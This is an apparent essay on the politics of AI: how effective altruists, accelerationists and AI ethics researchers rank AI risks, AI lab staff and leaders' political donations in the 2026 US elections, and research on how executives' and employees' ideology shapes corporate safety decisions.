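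The larger survey of effective altruists gives clearer evidence on priorities. In this overwhelmingly left-leaning group, 35% called AI risks a top priority, more than for any other cause. Climate change, a standard concern of the left, came near the bottom. The most involved members rated AI risks higher, and climate change lower, than less involved members did. Judging by their politics, one would probably have expected members to rank climate change above AI risks.

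### Effective altruism and the size of the stakes

The most likely explanation for that ranking, since party can't explain it, is the way effective altruists compare causes. They often multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. It saves 8,000 lives on average if we count only the 8 billion people alive today, but 100 million if we also count 100 trillion people who might live in the future. People who accept the second calculation are usually longtermists, who believe that effects on the very distant future matter most. They see the main danger from AI as a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

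Critics object that nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the chance of extinction, so the ranking of causes depends on a guess. This is a serious problem for comparing causes, but it is a weaker objection to worrying about AI itself. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within 20 years does not need to count future generations to find that alarming. The dispute is then about whether 5% is a reasonable estimate.

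### Accelerationism and the cost of delay

Accelerationists want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and they see stagnation as the main danger. The best-known statement of this view is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. Andreessen argues that growth comes from technology and free markets, and that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology has caused. He concludes that if AI is slowed, people will die of diseases and accidents it would have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder".

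Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he calls a campaign of demoralisation against technology. Fear of extinction and the moderation of hateful content have little in common technically, but to someone who regards delay as the harm, both are reasons people give for slowing down. In an essay earlier that year, "Why AI Will Save the World", he also called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error because AI is not alive and wants nothing, which puts him firmly among those who see AI as a tool.

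Andreessen describes techno-optimism as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and writes that its followers can be on the left or the right. But his position on regulation is political. He also rejects a universal basic income, whereas most of the technology founders surveyed in 2017 wanted to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes.

The weak point in Andreessen's argument is its assumption that a society can notice and fix its mistakes. This has been true of most technologies, and delaying a useful medicine does real harm. But people cannot correct a mistake that kills them or takes control away from them. His argument therefore depends on the claim that AI cannot act against people, which he mostly asserts. Even a system that is not alive can pursue an objective that its developers did not intend.

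### AI ethics and harm to people now

Researchers in the AI ethics tradition study what existing systems do to people, particularly people with little power. They come from computer science, law and the social sciences, and work on problems such as discrimination, surveillance, the treatment of workers who label training data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They consider these the main dangers because the harms are already happening and the people affected seldom have a say in how companies build the systems.

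In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's work on ethical AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres apply this outlook to the labs. The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the ambition to build a machine more intelligent than people came from twentieth-century eugenics by way of these movements. In their view, discriminatory attitudes from that history persist, and talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

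Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which readers could accept even if they reject the claims about eugenics. Engineers can test a system with a defined purpose, such as reading X-rays, under the conditions in which people will use it. Nobody can list those conditions for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks. Many people who fear a loss of control over AI would agree that general systems are hard to test.

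The historical argument has drawn more criticism. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of Torres's case lumps together movements that disagree with one another and overlooks a long tradition of left-wing enthusiasm for transforming humanity through technology. The label also covers both people who want to build very powerful AI quickly and people who want to stop its development. If the same ideology produces both positions, it cannot by itself explain why one lab holds back a model and another releases it.

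### Does an ideological origin make a risk estimate wrong?

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues make a more limited claim in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). They describe how effective altruists, longtermists and people who study human extinction built a research community around AI safety. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, which makes the community's moral convictions hard to separate from its claims to knowledge.

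Every research field has funders, prizes and career advice. More importantly, how someone came to believe something does not settle whether it is true. A forecaster may have arrived at a 10% chance of catastrophe by reading essays that longtermists funded, but whether the estimate is good depends on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them. Similarly, Andreessen's investments give him a reason to dislike regulation but do not refute his case for growth. Some of the best-known people who warn of catastrophe, such as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made their names in mainstream machine learning, not in effective altruism.

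Origins do matter to how much weight a reader should give to agreement. If 100 forecasters make independent errors, their average is far more reliable than one forecast. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they read the same essays and talk to the same colleagues, the 100 forecasts are worth only about two independent ones:

100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 2

The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation for AI risk. The calculation applies just as well to sceptics who learned their scepticism from one another. Ahmed and colleagues therefore give readers a reason to discount a consensus within the AI safety community, but no reason to think the risk is small.

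The surveys also show that effective altruists disagree with one another more than the movement's reputation suggests. The members Berg and colleagues surveyed expected others in the movement to rank AI risk and other threats to humanity's survival as the most promising causes, but members on average preferred global health and animal welfare.

### Is worldview a better guide than party?

Party alone would group most effective altruists with most AI ethics researchers, if the ethics researchers are as left-leaning as their concern with racism and corporate power suggests. Yet the two groups disagree about which danger should come first. They differ on how far to trust forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, and on how to weigh future people against people suffering now. None of the four political dimensions measures either difference. Views on regulation do help separate accelerationists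 from both groups.

The groups can overlap, however. A researcher can work on biased hiring tools and also fear losing control of AI. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the opposition between "Ethics" and "Alignment" a false binary and compare the stereotypes of each side with their real differences and similarities.

Using worldview to predict concern about AI risks can also be circular. If people count as accelerationists because they dismiss catastrophic risk, accelerationism will predict that dismissal perfectly without explaining it. Field's clusters have some of this problem because he built them partly from opinions about catastrophe. A fair comparison of worldview and party as predictors needs a measure of worldview that does not mention AI.

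In the larger survey of effective altruists, members who agreed more strongly that the very long-term future is the most important consideration gave higher priority to AI risks and lower priority to global health and climate change. These links were moderate. The survey also recorded political views, but the published regressions don't include them, so anyone with access to the responses could still test whether politics improves the prediction.

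## What do political donations from AI companies show?

Unlike the anonymous surveys of founders and researchers, the filings that the Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes name individual donors at particular labs.

Technology employees have long given mostly to Democrats. Pardes and Burke, in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right*, analysed gifts from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta before the 2022 midterm elections. Only 15% of the money went to Republican candidates or committees, though this was more than in either of the two previous election cycles.

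### Founders who moved to the Republicans

By 2024 some founders and investors had diverged politically from their staff. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $250 million that year helping Donald Trump and other Republicans. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, co-founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced that they would support Trump. Andreessen had endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and Horowitz later said he would also give to Kamala Harris. Other wealthy people in the industry continued to support the Democrats, including Reid Hoffman, a founding investor in OpenAI.

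Regulation seems to have mattered a lot to those who moved. Fortune (2024) described cryptocurrency investors who leaned conservative and objected to the Biden administration's rules on Bitcoin. This fits the 2017 survey, in which founders were close to Republican donors on regulation and to Democrats on most other issues.

Two leaders of frontier labs have since made large donations to Republican causes. In September 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a campaign. According to *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, the couple provided nearly a quarter of the money MAGA Inc. raised in six months.

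The other is Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, found that Brown's few earlier gifts had not gone to Republicans. In 2026 Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee.

Such gifts can express a belief or gain access to politicians, and the amount alone doesn't show which. The Brennan Center pointed out that groups supporting Trump were raising record sums in 2025 even though the Constitution bars him from running again. Their donors may therefore have wanted goodwill more than an election win. Shultz notes that Brown's change of party coincided with Anthropic's attempts to improve relations with the administration. But Brown gave to Blackburn a month after Blackburn had won her primary, when she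 no longer needed the money, and Shultz takes this as a sign of real enthusiasm.

### Two networks and a dispute over state laws

Since 2025, much of the industry's political money has gone to committees focused on AI. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose policies it thought would stifle innovation or help China take the lead in AI. Andreessen and Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and the Brockmans $25 million between them. Its affiliate Think Big spends on Democrats, and another affiliate, American Mission, spends on Republicans.

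Its main opponent is Public First Action, a nonprofit founded by former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat. It wants stronger safeguards and does not disclose its donors. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It has ties to three super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values PAC, for Republicans.

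Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* also describes a newer and much smaller group, Guardrails Alliance. Democratic organisers founded it with money from technology workers, and it campaigns for workers' rights and AI safety rules.

The two networks disagree most sharply about whether a single national standard should override state laws. Both want some protection for children online, and Leading the Future says it supports federal rules, so it would be misleading to call one network "for" regulation and the other "against" it.

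Neither network is tied to one party. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the Public First network spent $960,000 supporting Republican Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary and $263,000 supporting Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. A donation to Public First is therefore good evidence that the donor wants AI safety laws, but a poor guide to how they vote.

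### What each company gave in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic is the only one of the five labs to have put company money into the Public First network. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, citing the dangers of misuse and of models acting outside their users' control (Anthropic, 2026), and another $20 million in July. Anthropic says that Public First Action cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. However, a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC.

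Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May. That gift carried no such condition, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* searched FEC filings for donations from people who listed Anthropic or OpenAI as their employer. By the end of March 2026, it had found 302 donations from Anthropic staff, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI staff, worth more than $300,000. Transformer covers AI policy, and its main donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work.

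The article focuses on hard money, which is donated directly to a candidate's campaign. The law caps these donations at $3,500 per election, or $7,000 for a primary and general election together. Campaigns value hard money because they can spend it on staff and rallies as they choose, while a super PAC has to work separately from the campaign.

The median Anthropic donor gave $6,500 to campaigns, and the average across all gifts was more than $12,500. Three donors gave at least $285,000 between them, nearly a third of the total. These figures imply about 70 donors at a company with well over a thousand employees.

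Transformer also runs a tracker of gifts to AI-related candidates and committees. Its method, set out in Transformer's *About This Tracker*, is to collect new filings every six hours, group different spellings of an employer's name, and follow gifts made through intermediaries to their final recipient. In October 2026 the Transformer tracker listed $5.29 million from people at Anthropic, including Amodei:

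| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public First | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Alex Bores | $790,000 |
| Seven candidates for Congress | about $780,000 |
| AnthroPAC | about $360,000 |
| Public First's Democratic and Republican affiliates | $205,000 |

Employees fund AnthroPAC, Anthropic's own committee, through voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year each, and it gives to candidates of both parties, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains. The seven candidates were all Democrats, and three of them (Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel) received 84% of the money that went to candidates.

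At Google, executives gave differently from other employees. A June 2026 snapshot from the Transformer tracker shows $274,451 from Google employees, most of it from engineers and researchers to Wiener, Bores and other Democrats. Six people, most of them executives, gave $18,500 to Ricketts, a Republican. One of the executives, Kent Walker, gave $3,500 each to Ricketts and Haley Stevens, a Democrat, which looks more like maintaining ties with both parties than expressing an ideology.

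Meta's political spending from company funds has gone mostly to state politics. In 2025 it set up one committee for California, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and another for races elsewhere, the American Technology Excellence Project. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, found that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20% of the money given to outside groups in California's legislative races. Those groups had spent more than $128 million by 29 October, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. Meta's spending is good evidence of what it wants from state legislators, but it doesn't show what its managers or researchers think.

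Musk's donations have followed party lines more than AI policy. In June 2025 he gave $5 million each to MAGA Inc. and the two main super PACs for Republicans in Congress, about a week before he announced his own party. None of the three exists to influence AI law, so these gifts are better evidence of Musk's general politics than a gift to Public First or Leading the Future would be. The evidence is still imperfect because Musk's companies depend heavily on government contracts.

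### Why the money went to Bores and Wiener

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, and Wiener, a California state senator, both ran for Congress in 2026 after leading the effort to pass state laws on the safety of advanced AI. That made them especially suitable candidates for donors who wanted similar federal laws. Some users of LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, also publicly appealed for support for particular candidates.

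Leading the Future was interested in Bores for the opposite reason. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, writes that AI super PACs copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of raising a very large fund to punish candidates who favour regulation and reward allies in both parties. If the strategy works, other politicians become reluctant to propose regulation.

By February 2026 the network had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). By the primary in June, Leading the Future had spent about $8.2 million and groups favouring AI safeguards more than $19 million (Fearn, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, 2026). Other counts differ because they include different groups. Sledge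 counts $21.3 million from the two main networks alone, out of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think about regulating AI.

Both networks became more cautious after that. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Giving money to a candidate who is certain to win can build a relationship, but it is weak evidence of whom the donor would prefer in a close race.

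Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress in November and that super PACs favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million of that on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The network had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign.

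The safety side had some success. In Colorado, the Public First network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican who lost his seat to Rutinel. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican who lost after Leading the Future had supported her in the primary.

### OpenAI's president and staff on opposite sides

OpenAI is the most revealing case because its president and the employees who gave to AI causes paid for opposite sides of the same race. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At Anthropic, they found staff and chief executive giving to the same committees. At OpenAI, the Brockmans' $25 million helped to fund the campaign against Bores, while employees gave:

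- $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance, from two people
- $200,000 to Dream NYC, from one person
- $86,000 directly to Bores, from 16 people
- $93,000 directly to Wiener, from 17 people

None of the employees gave as much as Brockman gave to Leading the Future. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a much smaller amount, $7,000, to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who had introduced an AI safety bill.

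In May 2026 OpenAI employees also pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about its links to Leading the Future. On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that OpenAI has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that the company does not direct the network.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* questions how separate OpenAI and Leading the Future were. Lehane advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliated nonprofit, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. Leading the Future and OpenAI denied that the company had provided money.

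Stan (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, that Brockman had told staff he no longer planned to make the second of two $25 million gifts to the network and had called the matter a distraction. Lovely (2026) used internal messages to describe the part employees played in his change of plan, in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

Researchers who average donations to measure a firm's ideology have to choose whether to count each dollar or each donor equally, and for OpenAI the choice reverses the result. The four employee sums above total $584,000, while the Brockmans account for about 98% of the money that people connected with OpenAI put into this dispute. The company therefore appears firmly opposed to state AI laws if each dollar counts equally, but appears to favour them if each donor does.

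Some trackers treat a leader's donations as the company's. In July 2026, White's publication, Citation Needed, attributed $199 million in political contributions to 18 AI-related companies, 25% of it to OpenAI. That share is about $50 million, roughly what the Brockmans had given to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. OpenAI says it gave nothing itself.

Counting donors equally also has a problem, because the employees who gave are unlikely to represent OpenAI's workforce. Transformer noticed that many of the largest donors seemed to work on AI safety. In a June snapshot of its tracker, ten of the eleven OpenAI donors to Bores and Wiener listed research or engineering jobs. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that the donors were a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, secure jobs. Employees who agreed with Brockman may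 have seen no need to add to the $25 million.

### A handful of donors

At all three labs with usable figures, a few people gave most of the money.

| Staff of | Total | Period | Given by the largest donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including Amodei | $5.29 million | to October 2026 | about 78%, from six people |
| OpenAI, excluding Brockman | $584,000 | January 2025 to June 2026 | about 68%, from one person |
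| Google DeepMind | at least $320,000 | January 2025 to June 2026 | about 78%, from one person |

The totals are not strictly comparable because Anthropic's covers a longer period and only AI-related recipients, while OpenAI's is the sum of the four amounts that Mission Local listed. The OpenAI donor is Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC. At Google DeepMind, one software engineer gave $250,000 to Public First. Without that gift, the lab's total would be about $70,000, and more than a quarter of that came from four people who gave to Wiener. One of the four, Alex Turner, had recently resigned.

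These donors' views may matter inside their labs, but they are very weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think. In Transformer's count of donations up to March 2026, Anthropic's donors gave nearly three times as much as OpenAI's. Some of that gap could come from differences in pay or in how many staff belong to the effective altruism movement, which encourages giving.

The records also have gaps. Campaigns don't have to itemise a donor's gifts until they total more than $200, so small donations are often missing. Like many foreign researchers, Demis Hassabis, the British chief executive of Google DeepMind, cannot legally donate to US campaigns, so the records don't show his politics.

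Donation records can also list the wrong employer. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from a person who had left for Anthropic in 2024. That is nearly 6% of the OpenAI total, though the same error would be trivial in a large dataset.

### Why these gifts cannot predict safety priorities

Many donors to Bores and Public First chose them because of their position on AI safety. If a researcher found that labs whose staff give to these recipients do more about catastrophic risk, the finding would therefore show only that people who care about AI safety work at labs that care about it, not that left-wing politics makes a lab more cautious. Using accelerationism to predict who dismisses catastrophic risk is circular in the same way.

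Converting the gifts into a left-right score would hide the problem without solving it. For example, ten employees of one lab might have general views spread evenly from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, but all want an AI safety law and each give $7,000 to its sponsor, a Democrat who scores −0.8. A CFscore, which averages the scores of a donor's recipients, would place all ten at −0.8, although their true average is 0. At a second lab, ten people with the same spread of views might oppose the law and give to a Republican who scores +0.8. A researcher comparing the two labs would find a strong link between ideology and support for the safety law, even though the labs do not differ in general ideology.

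Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's Alignment Science team until May 2026, gave $100,000 to Public First's Democratic affiliate and $100,000 to its Republican one. A donation score based only on those two gifts could place Leike near the centre, although both gifts were about AI policy. Leike's gifts to individual candidates on Transformer's list all went to Democrats.

The timing and location of some donations also suggest an interest in particular laws. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, reported that Anthropic employees were donating in Massachusetts while the state's legislators considered new AI safety rules. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, so its employees seem more likely to have donated because of the rules than out of a general interest in Massachusetts politics.

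Donations could still help test whether ideology matters if researchers chose more carefully which ones to study. The best evidence would be gifts people made before AI became a campaign issue or before they joined a lab, and gifts to candidates who have taken no position on AI. Transformer's first count may include some gifts to such candidates. Bores and Wiener received about a third of the $880,000 from Anthropic staff. Sorting the other recipients by whether they had any connection with AI policy would give a cleaner measure of the donors' general politics.

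## How can the politics of leaders and staff reach a firm's safety decisions?

Greg Brockman and some OpenAI employees funded opposite sides of the same election race, but a donation does not change how a lab tests a model. A person's politics can affect safety only by influencing decisions inside the company. Suppose a lab is about to release a model when a test gives an unclear result on whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Managers can delay the release for another month of testing or go ahead. Politics could affect what happens next in at least five ways.

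### From a belief to a decision

Leaders can affect a firm's safety decisions most directly by acting on their own values. In 1984 the management researchers Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason proposed upper echelons theory, the idea that a company's choices partly reflect the values and experience of its top managers. An executive who believes that a company's main duty is to its shareholders might release a new model, while one who thinks it owes as much to the public might delay the release. If the theory is right, a company's conduct should change when a new leader arrives, and change more when that leader has more power. Other theorists expect little change because competitors, regulators and a company's own habits leave any leader with few options.

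Politics may also affect which dangers leaders notice. Earlier research found that American liberals tend to blame workplace injuries on unsafe conditions, while conservatives tend to blame the worker. *The Conditional Role of Ideology in Workplace Injury Causal Attribution* (Lyon, 2025) found that the size of this difference depends on income. A manager who blames the worker has less reason to inspect the machine. Similarly, a lab leader who thinks of AI as a tool may look for misuse by customers and never test whether a model would resist being switched off. If politics does affect what leaders notice, companies whose leaders differ politically should also differ in what they measure, even where measuring takes few resources.

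Selection works through hiring and resignations. People who would delay a release apply to labs with a reputation for caution and leave labs without one. If selection is at work, new recruits will resemble their colleagues from the first day, and those who don't fit will leave sooner. The founding of Anthropic by former OpenAI staff may be an example, though the two groups differed more obviously over AI risk than over party politics.

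If socialisation is at work, employees' views, or at least their behaviour, should move towards the leader's over several years after they join, and move again when the leader changes. Employees can change how they behave without changing their minds. Kaitlin Wowak, who studies product recalls, explained in Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* that managers make the decisions they think their superiors want, because those superiors hire, fire and give raises.

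Finally, staff can put pressure on their leaders by objecting to a release, talking to reporters or threatening to resign. If this pressure works, employees' politics should help predict a company's conduct even after researchers account for the chief executive's politics, especially where skilled staff are hard to replace.

All five routes can produce the same correlation between the politics of a company's people and what the company does, so the correlation alone cannot show which route produced it.

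### Medical recalls

The closest parallel to an AI lab's release decision comes from recalls of medical products. In *The Politics of Product Safety*, Wowak, Busenbark and colleagues (2025) used donation records to score how liberal the top executives of 88 firms were. The firms issued 4,072 serious recalls between 2002 and 2015. Firms whose management teams were one standard deviation more liberal than average issued 1.10 fewer recalls a year. That is about a third of the average of roughly 3.3 recalls per firm per year, assuming all 88 firms were in the data for all 14 years.

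However, those more liberal teams also took 22 days longer to start a recall than more conservative teams did. This complicates the first result, since a firm with few recalls may have safe products or may be leaving faulty ones on sale.

Firms with more liberal teams may have had fewer recalls because their products were safer or because they were more reluctant to recall them. To find out which, Wowak and colleagues looked at adverse events related to product quality. Firms with more liberal teams had fewer of these events, which partly explained their lower number of recalls, so their products probably were safer. But the researchers added this analysis after seeing their main results, and because it explains only part of the difference, these firms may also have been somewhat reluctant to recall products.

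Wowak and colleagues started from the idea that liberal leaders put customers' safety first and conservative leaders put financial returns first. This idea fits the number of recalls better than their speed. Leaders who care about returns may act faster because an early recall often costs less than a late one. The difference in speed may also arise because careful firms catch the obvious faults before a product goes on sale, and the remaining faults take longer to diagnose. In that case, the 22-day difference would not mean that liberal teams cared less about patients once something had gone wrong.

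Politically mixed teams had about as few recalls as liberal teams and were about as fast as conservative ones. This result also comes from a later addition to the analysis, but it agrees with *CEO-board political alignment and firm performance*, which found that companies performed worse when the chief executive and the board shared the same politics. The proposed reason is that people with similar outlooks miss the same things.

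A company's political activity can also affect safety without anyone acting on an ideology, since a company may lobby simply to increase its profits. Giannetti and Srinivasan (2022), in *Corporate lobbying and product recalls*, argue that lobbying leads medical device companies to put less emphasis on product safety, and so to recall more products.

### Investors, boards and injured workers

A study of workplace safety suggests that commercial pressure and ideology may also work together. In *Institutional Investor Activism and Employee Safety* (2022), Shi, Xia and Meyer-Doyle used data on individual workplaces and found that injury and illness got worse at companies under pressure from activist investors, funds that buy shares in a company and push it to change. The effect was stronger when the investor was not liberal, and also when the company's board was not liberal.

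The board result suggests that directors' politics influence how much financial pressure reaches the workers. If so, two boards under the same pressure from investors can respond differently, and commercial interest and ideology are not simple alternatives. But activist investors often target companies that are doing badly, which may have been about to cut costs anyway. "Not liberal" also covers moderates and people with no clear politics, so the study does not directly compare liberals with conservatives.

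### How much does the chief executive matter?

Much of the other research concerns corporate social responsibility, meaning voluntary policies that benefit workers, customers or the public beyond what the law requires. *Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) scored the politics of 249 chief executives from their donations in the ten years before they took the job, which are less likely than later donations to reflect the job itself.

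Companies under liberal chief executives made greater advances in social responsibility, and the link was stronger when the chief executive had more power, as upper echelons theory predicts. The effect of power is harder to explain if boards merely chose liberals to run companies that were already responsible. Conservative chief executives' support for social responsibility programmes depended more on recent profits, and the researchers described them as "fair weather supporters" who paid for such programmes when they could spare the money (quoted in Social Science Space, 2013). A similar pattern at an AI lab would become visible only when money was short. A later study of 751 chief executives, *The effects of political orientation on corporate social (ir)responsibility* (2019), also linked liberal leadership to more responsible and less irresponsible conduct.

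Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, estimated that chief executives account for about 30% of the variation in companies' social responsibility. Politics can explain only part of this influence, because the estimate covers everything about a chief executive, including skill, experience and personality.

The estimate of leaders' influence also depends on the method. If a company scores 5 under one chief executive, 10 under the next and 12 under a third, older methods compare the second leader's 10 with the company's average of 9, a difference of 1. Wernicke and colleagues compare it with the 5 that the second leader inherited, a difference of 5. This is fairer to leaders who take over a company in poor condition, but it usually makes leaders look more important. Wernicke and colleagues also found that chief executives explained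 more of the variation in responsible acts than in irresponsible ones. Avoiding harm is closer to what most people mean by safety, so the 30% may overstate leaders' influence on safety.

Other studies have found no effect of the chief executive's politics. *Dispositional sources of managerial discretion* suggests that personality may explain why earlier results on social responsibility conflict. Among 302 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, liberals did more for social responsibility and conservatives cut more jobs. Both links were stronger among extraverts, who may be better at persuading colleagues. Narcissism strengthened only the link between liberalism and social responsibility.

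Results on business risk are just as mixed. *CEO political ideology and payout policy* (2025) found that a chief executive's conservatism had no effect on a firm's research spending, capital spending, performance or value. *CEO political ideology and voluntary forward-looking disclosure* summarises earlier work that found Republican chief executives more cautious about investment and finance. But the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Conservative CEOs pursue riskier international deals than liberals do* reports that conservatives chose riskier deals when their companies expanded abroad. A leader's party is therefore little help in predicting how much risk the leader will accept with a new technology.

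### Employees as a political force

Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick (2017), in *Red, blue, and purple firms*, introduced the idea of organisational political ideology, the prevailing political leaning of a firm's whole staff. They measured it by combining employees' donations to the two main parties. For Fortune 500 companies from 1998 to 2012, they compared this leaning with a general rating of social responsibility, the share of women in top management, and health cover for gay employees' partners. Liberal-leaning companies tended to do better on all three, even after the researchers accounted for the chief executive's ideology.

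The link was stronger in industries where social responsibility was rare, in companies that relied heavily on skilled people, and under chief executives who had been at the company for a long time. Gupta suggested in LSE Business Review that firms in fields such as information technology leave more decisions to employees. Staff may therefore have influence without organising a protest.

Two of the three outcomes are causes that American liberals already favour, so a link with liberal staff is not surprising. The link could also arise because liberals prefer to work for companies that already have such policies. It does not show that liberal staff would build a more reliable product. The recall study is a better guide to safety because people oppose faulty medical devices whatever their politics.

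A much larger study of companies' public positions can be used to test for selection. In *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze roughly 52,000 news articles and press releases on 836 companies. They found 9,917 stances on nine issues that divide the parties, such as climate change, abortion and guns. Almost all the stances were liberal, and 63% concerned climate. The researchers measured the politics of employees, executives and directors by matching them to voter registration records.

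Companies with more Democrats in any of these groups took more liberal stances. The researchers then compared each company with itself over time. Suppose one company's staff are 70% Democrats and it takes three liberal stances a year, while another's are 40% Democrats and it takes one. Comparing the two links a higher share of Democrats to more liberal stances. But if the first company's share rises to 80% and it still takes three stances a year, its staff's politics appear to have made no difference.

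In this second comparison, most of the links shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Only the link with the share of Democrats on the board remained clear, particularly for climate. Conway and colleagues infer that companies with liberal positions attract liberal employees and executives, who don't necessarily cause those positions.

The researchers also examined what happened after a Democrat joined the leadership and increased the number of Democrats there. In 65 cases involving top executives, the company took 0.34 additional liberal stances that year, a 47% increase over the average, but the effect faded within a year. In 50 cases involving directors, there was no detectable effect, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one. The comparison over time suggests that directors matter most, but new arrivals had a detectable effect only when they were executives.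 Leaders probably have some influence, but these results don't establish which leaders have it or how long it lasts.

On issues other than climate, companies' stances were most strongly linked to their customers' politics. A company whose customers were 10 percentage points more Democratic took 0.22 more liberal stances a year, compared with 0.021 for the same difference among employees and 0.009 among directors. The customer estimate is less certain because the data cover the Twitter followers of only about 137 companies and cannot show changes within a company over time.

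The number of stances per company also rose from about 0.5 in 2018 to 2.0 in 2021, then fell to 0.7 by 2024. Staff and boards are unlikely to have changed that much in six years. Conway and colleagues found that companies tend to speak out when an issue is in the news, so what looks like conviction may partly be a response to public attention.

### Do people move towards their leader?

*Do CEOs Affect Employees' Political Choices?* (Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang, 2017) examined political donations at about 1,500 large American companies from 1999 to 2014. Employees who donated gave roughly three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates. Shared interests could explain this, since an oil company's boss and staff may both want a senator who favours drilling.

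The researchers therefore looked at changes of chief executive. When a new chief executive supported different candidates, employees tended to shift their donations towards those candidates too. This was also true when the previous chief executive had died or retired, which makes it unlikely that a change in the company's politics had caused the departure. The link between chief executives' and employees' donations was five times as strong at companies that reported spending money to recommend candidates to their staff. At one of them, the coal company Murray Energy, 95.5% of employee donations to candidates the chief executive backed came within a week of the appeal to staff.

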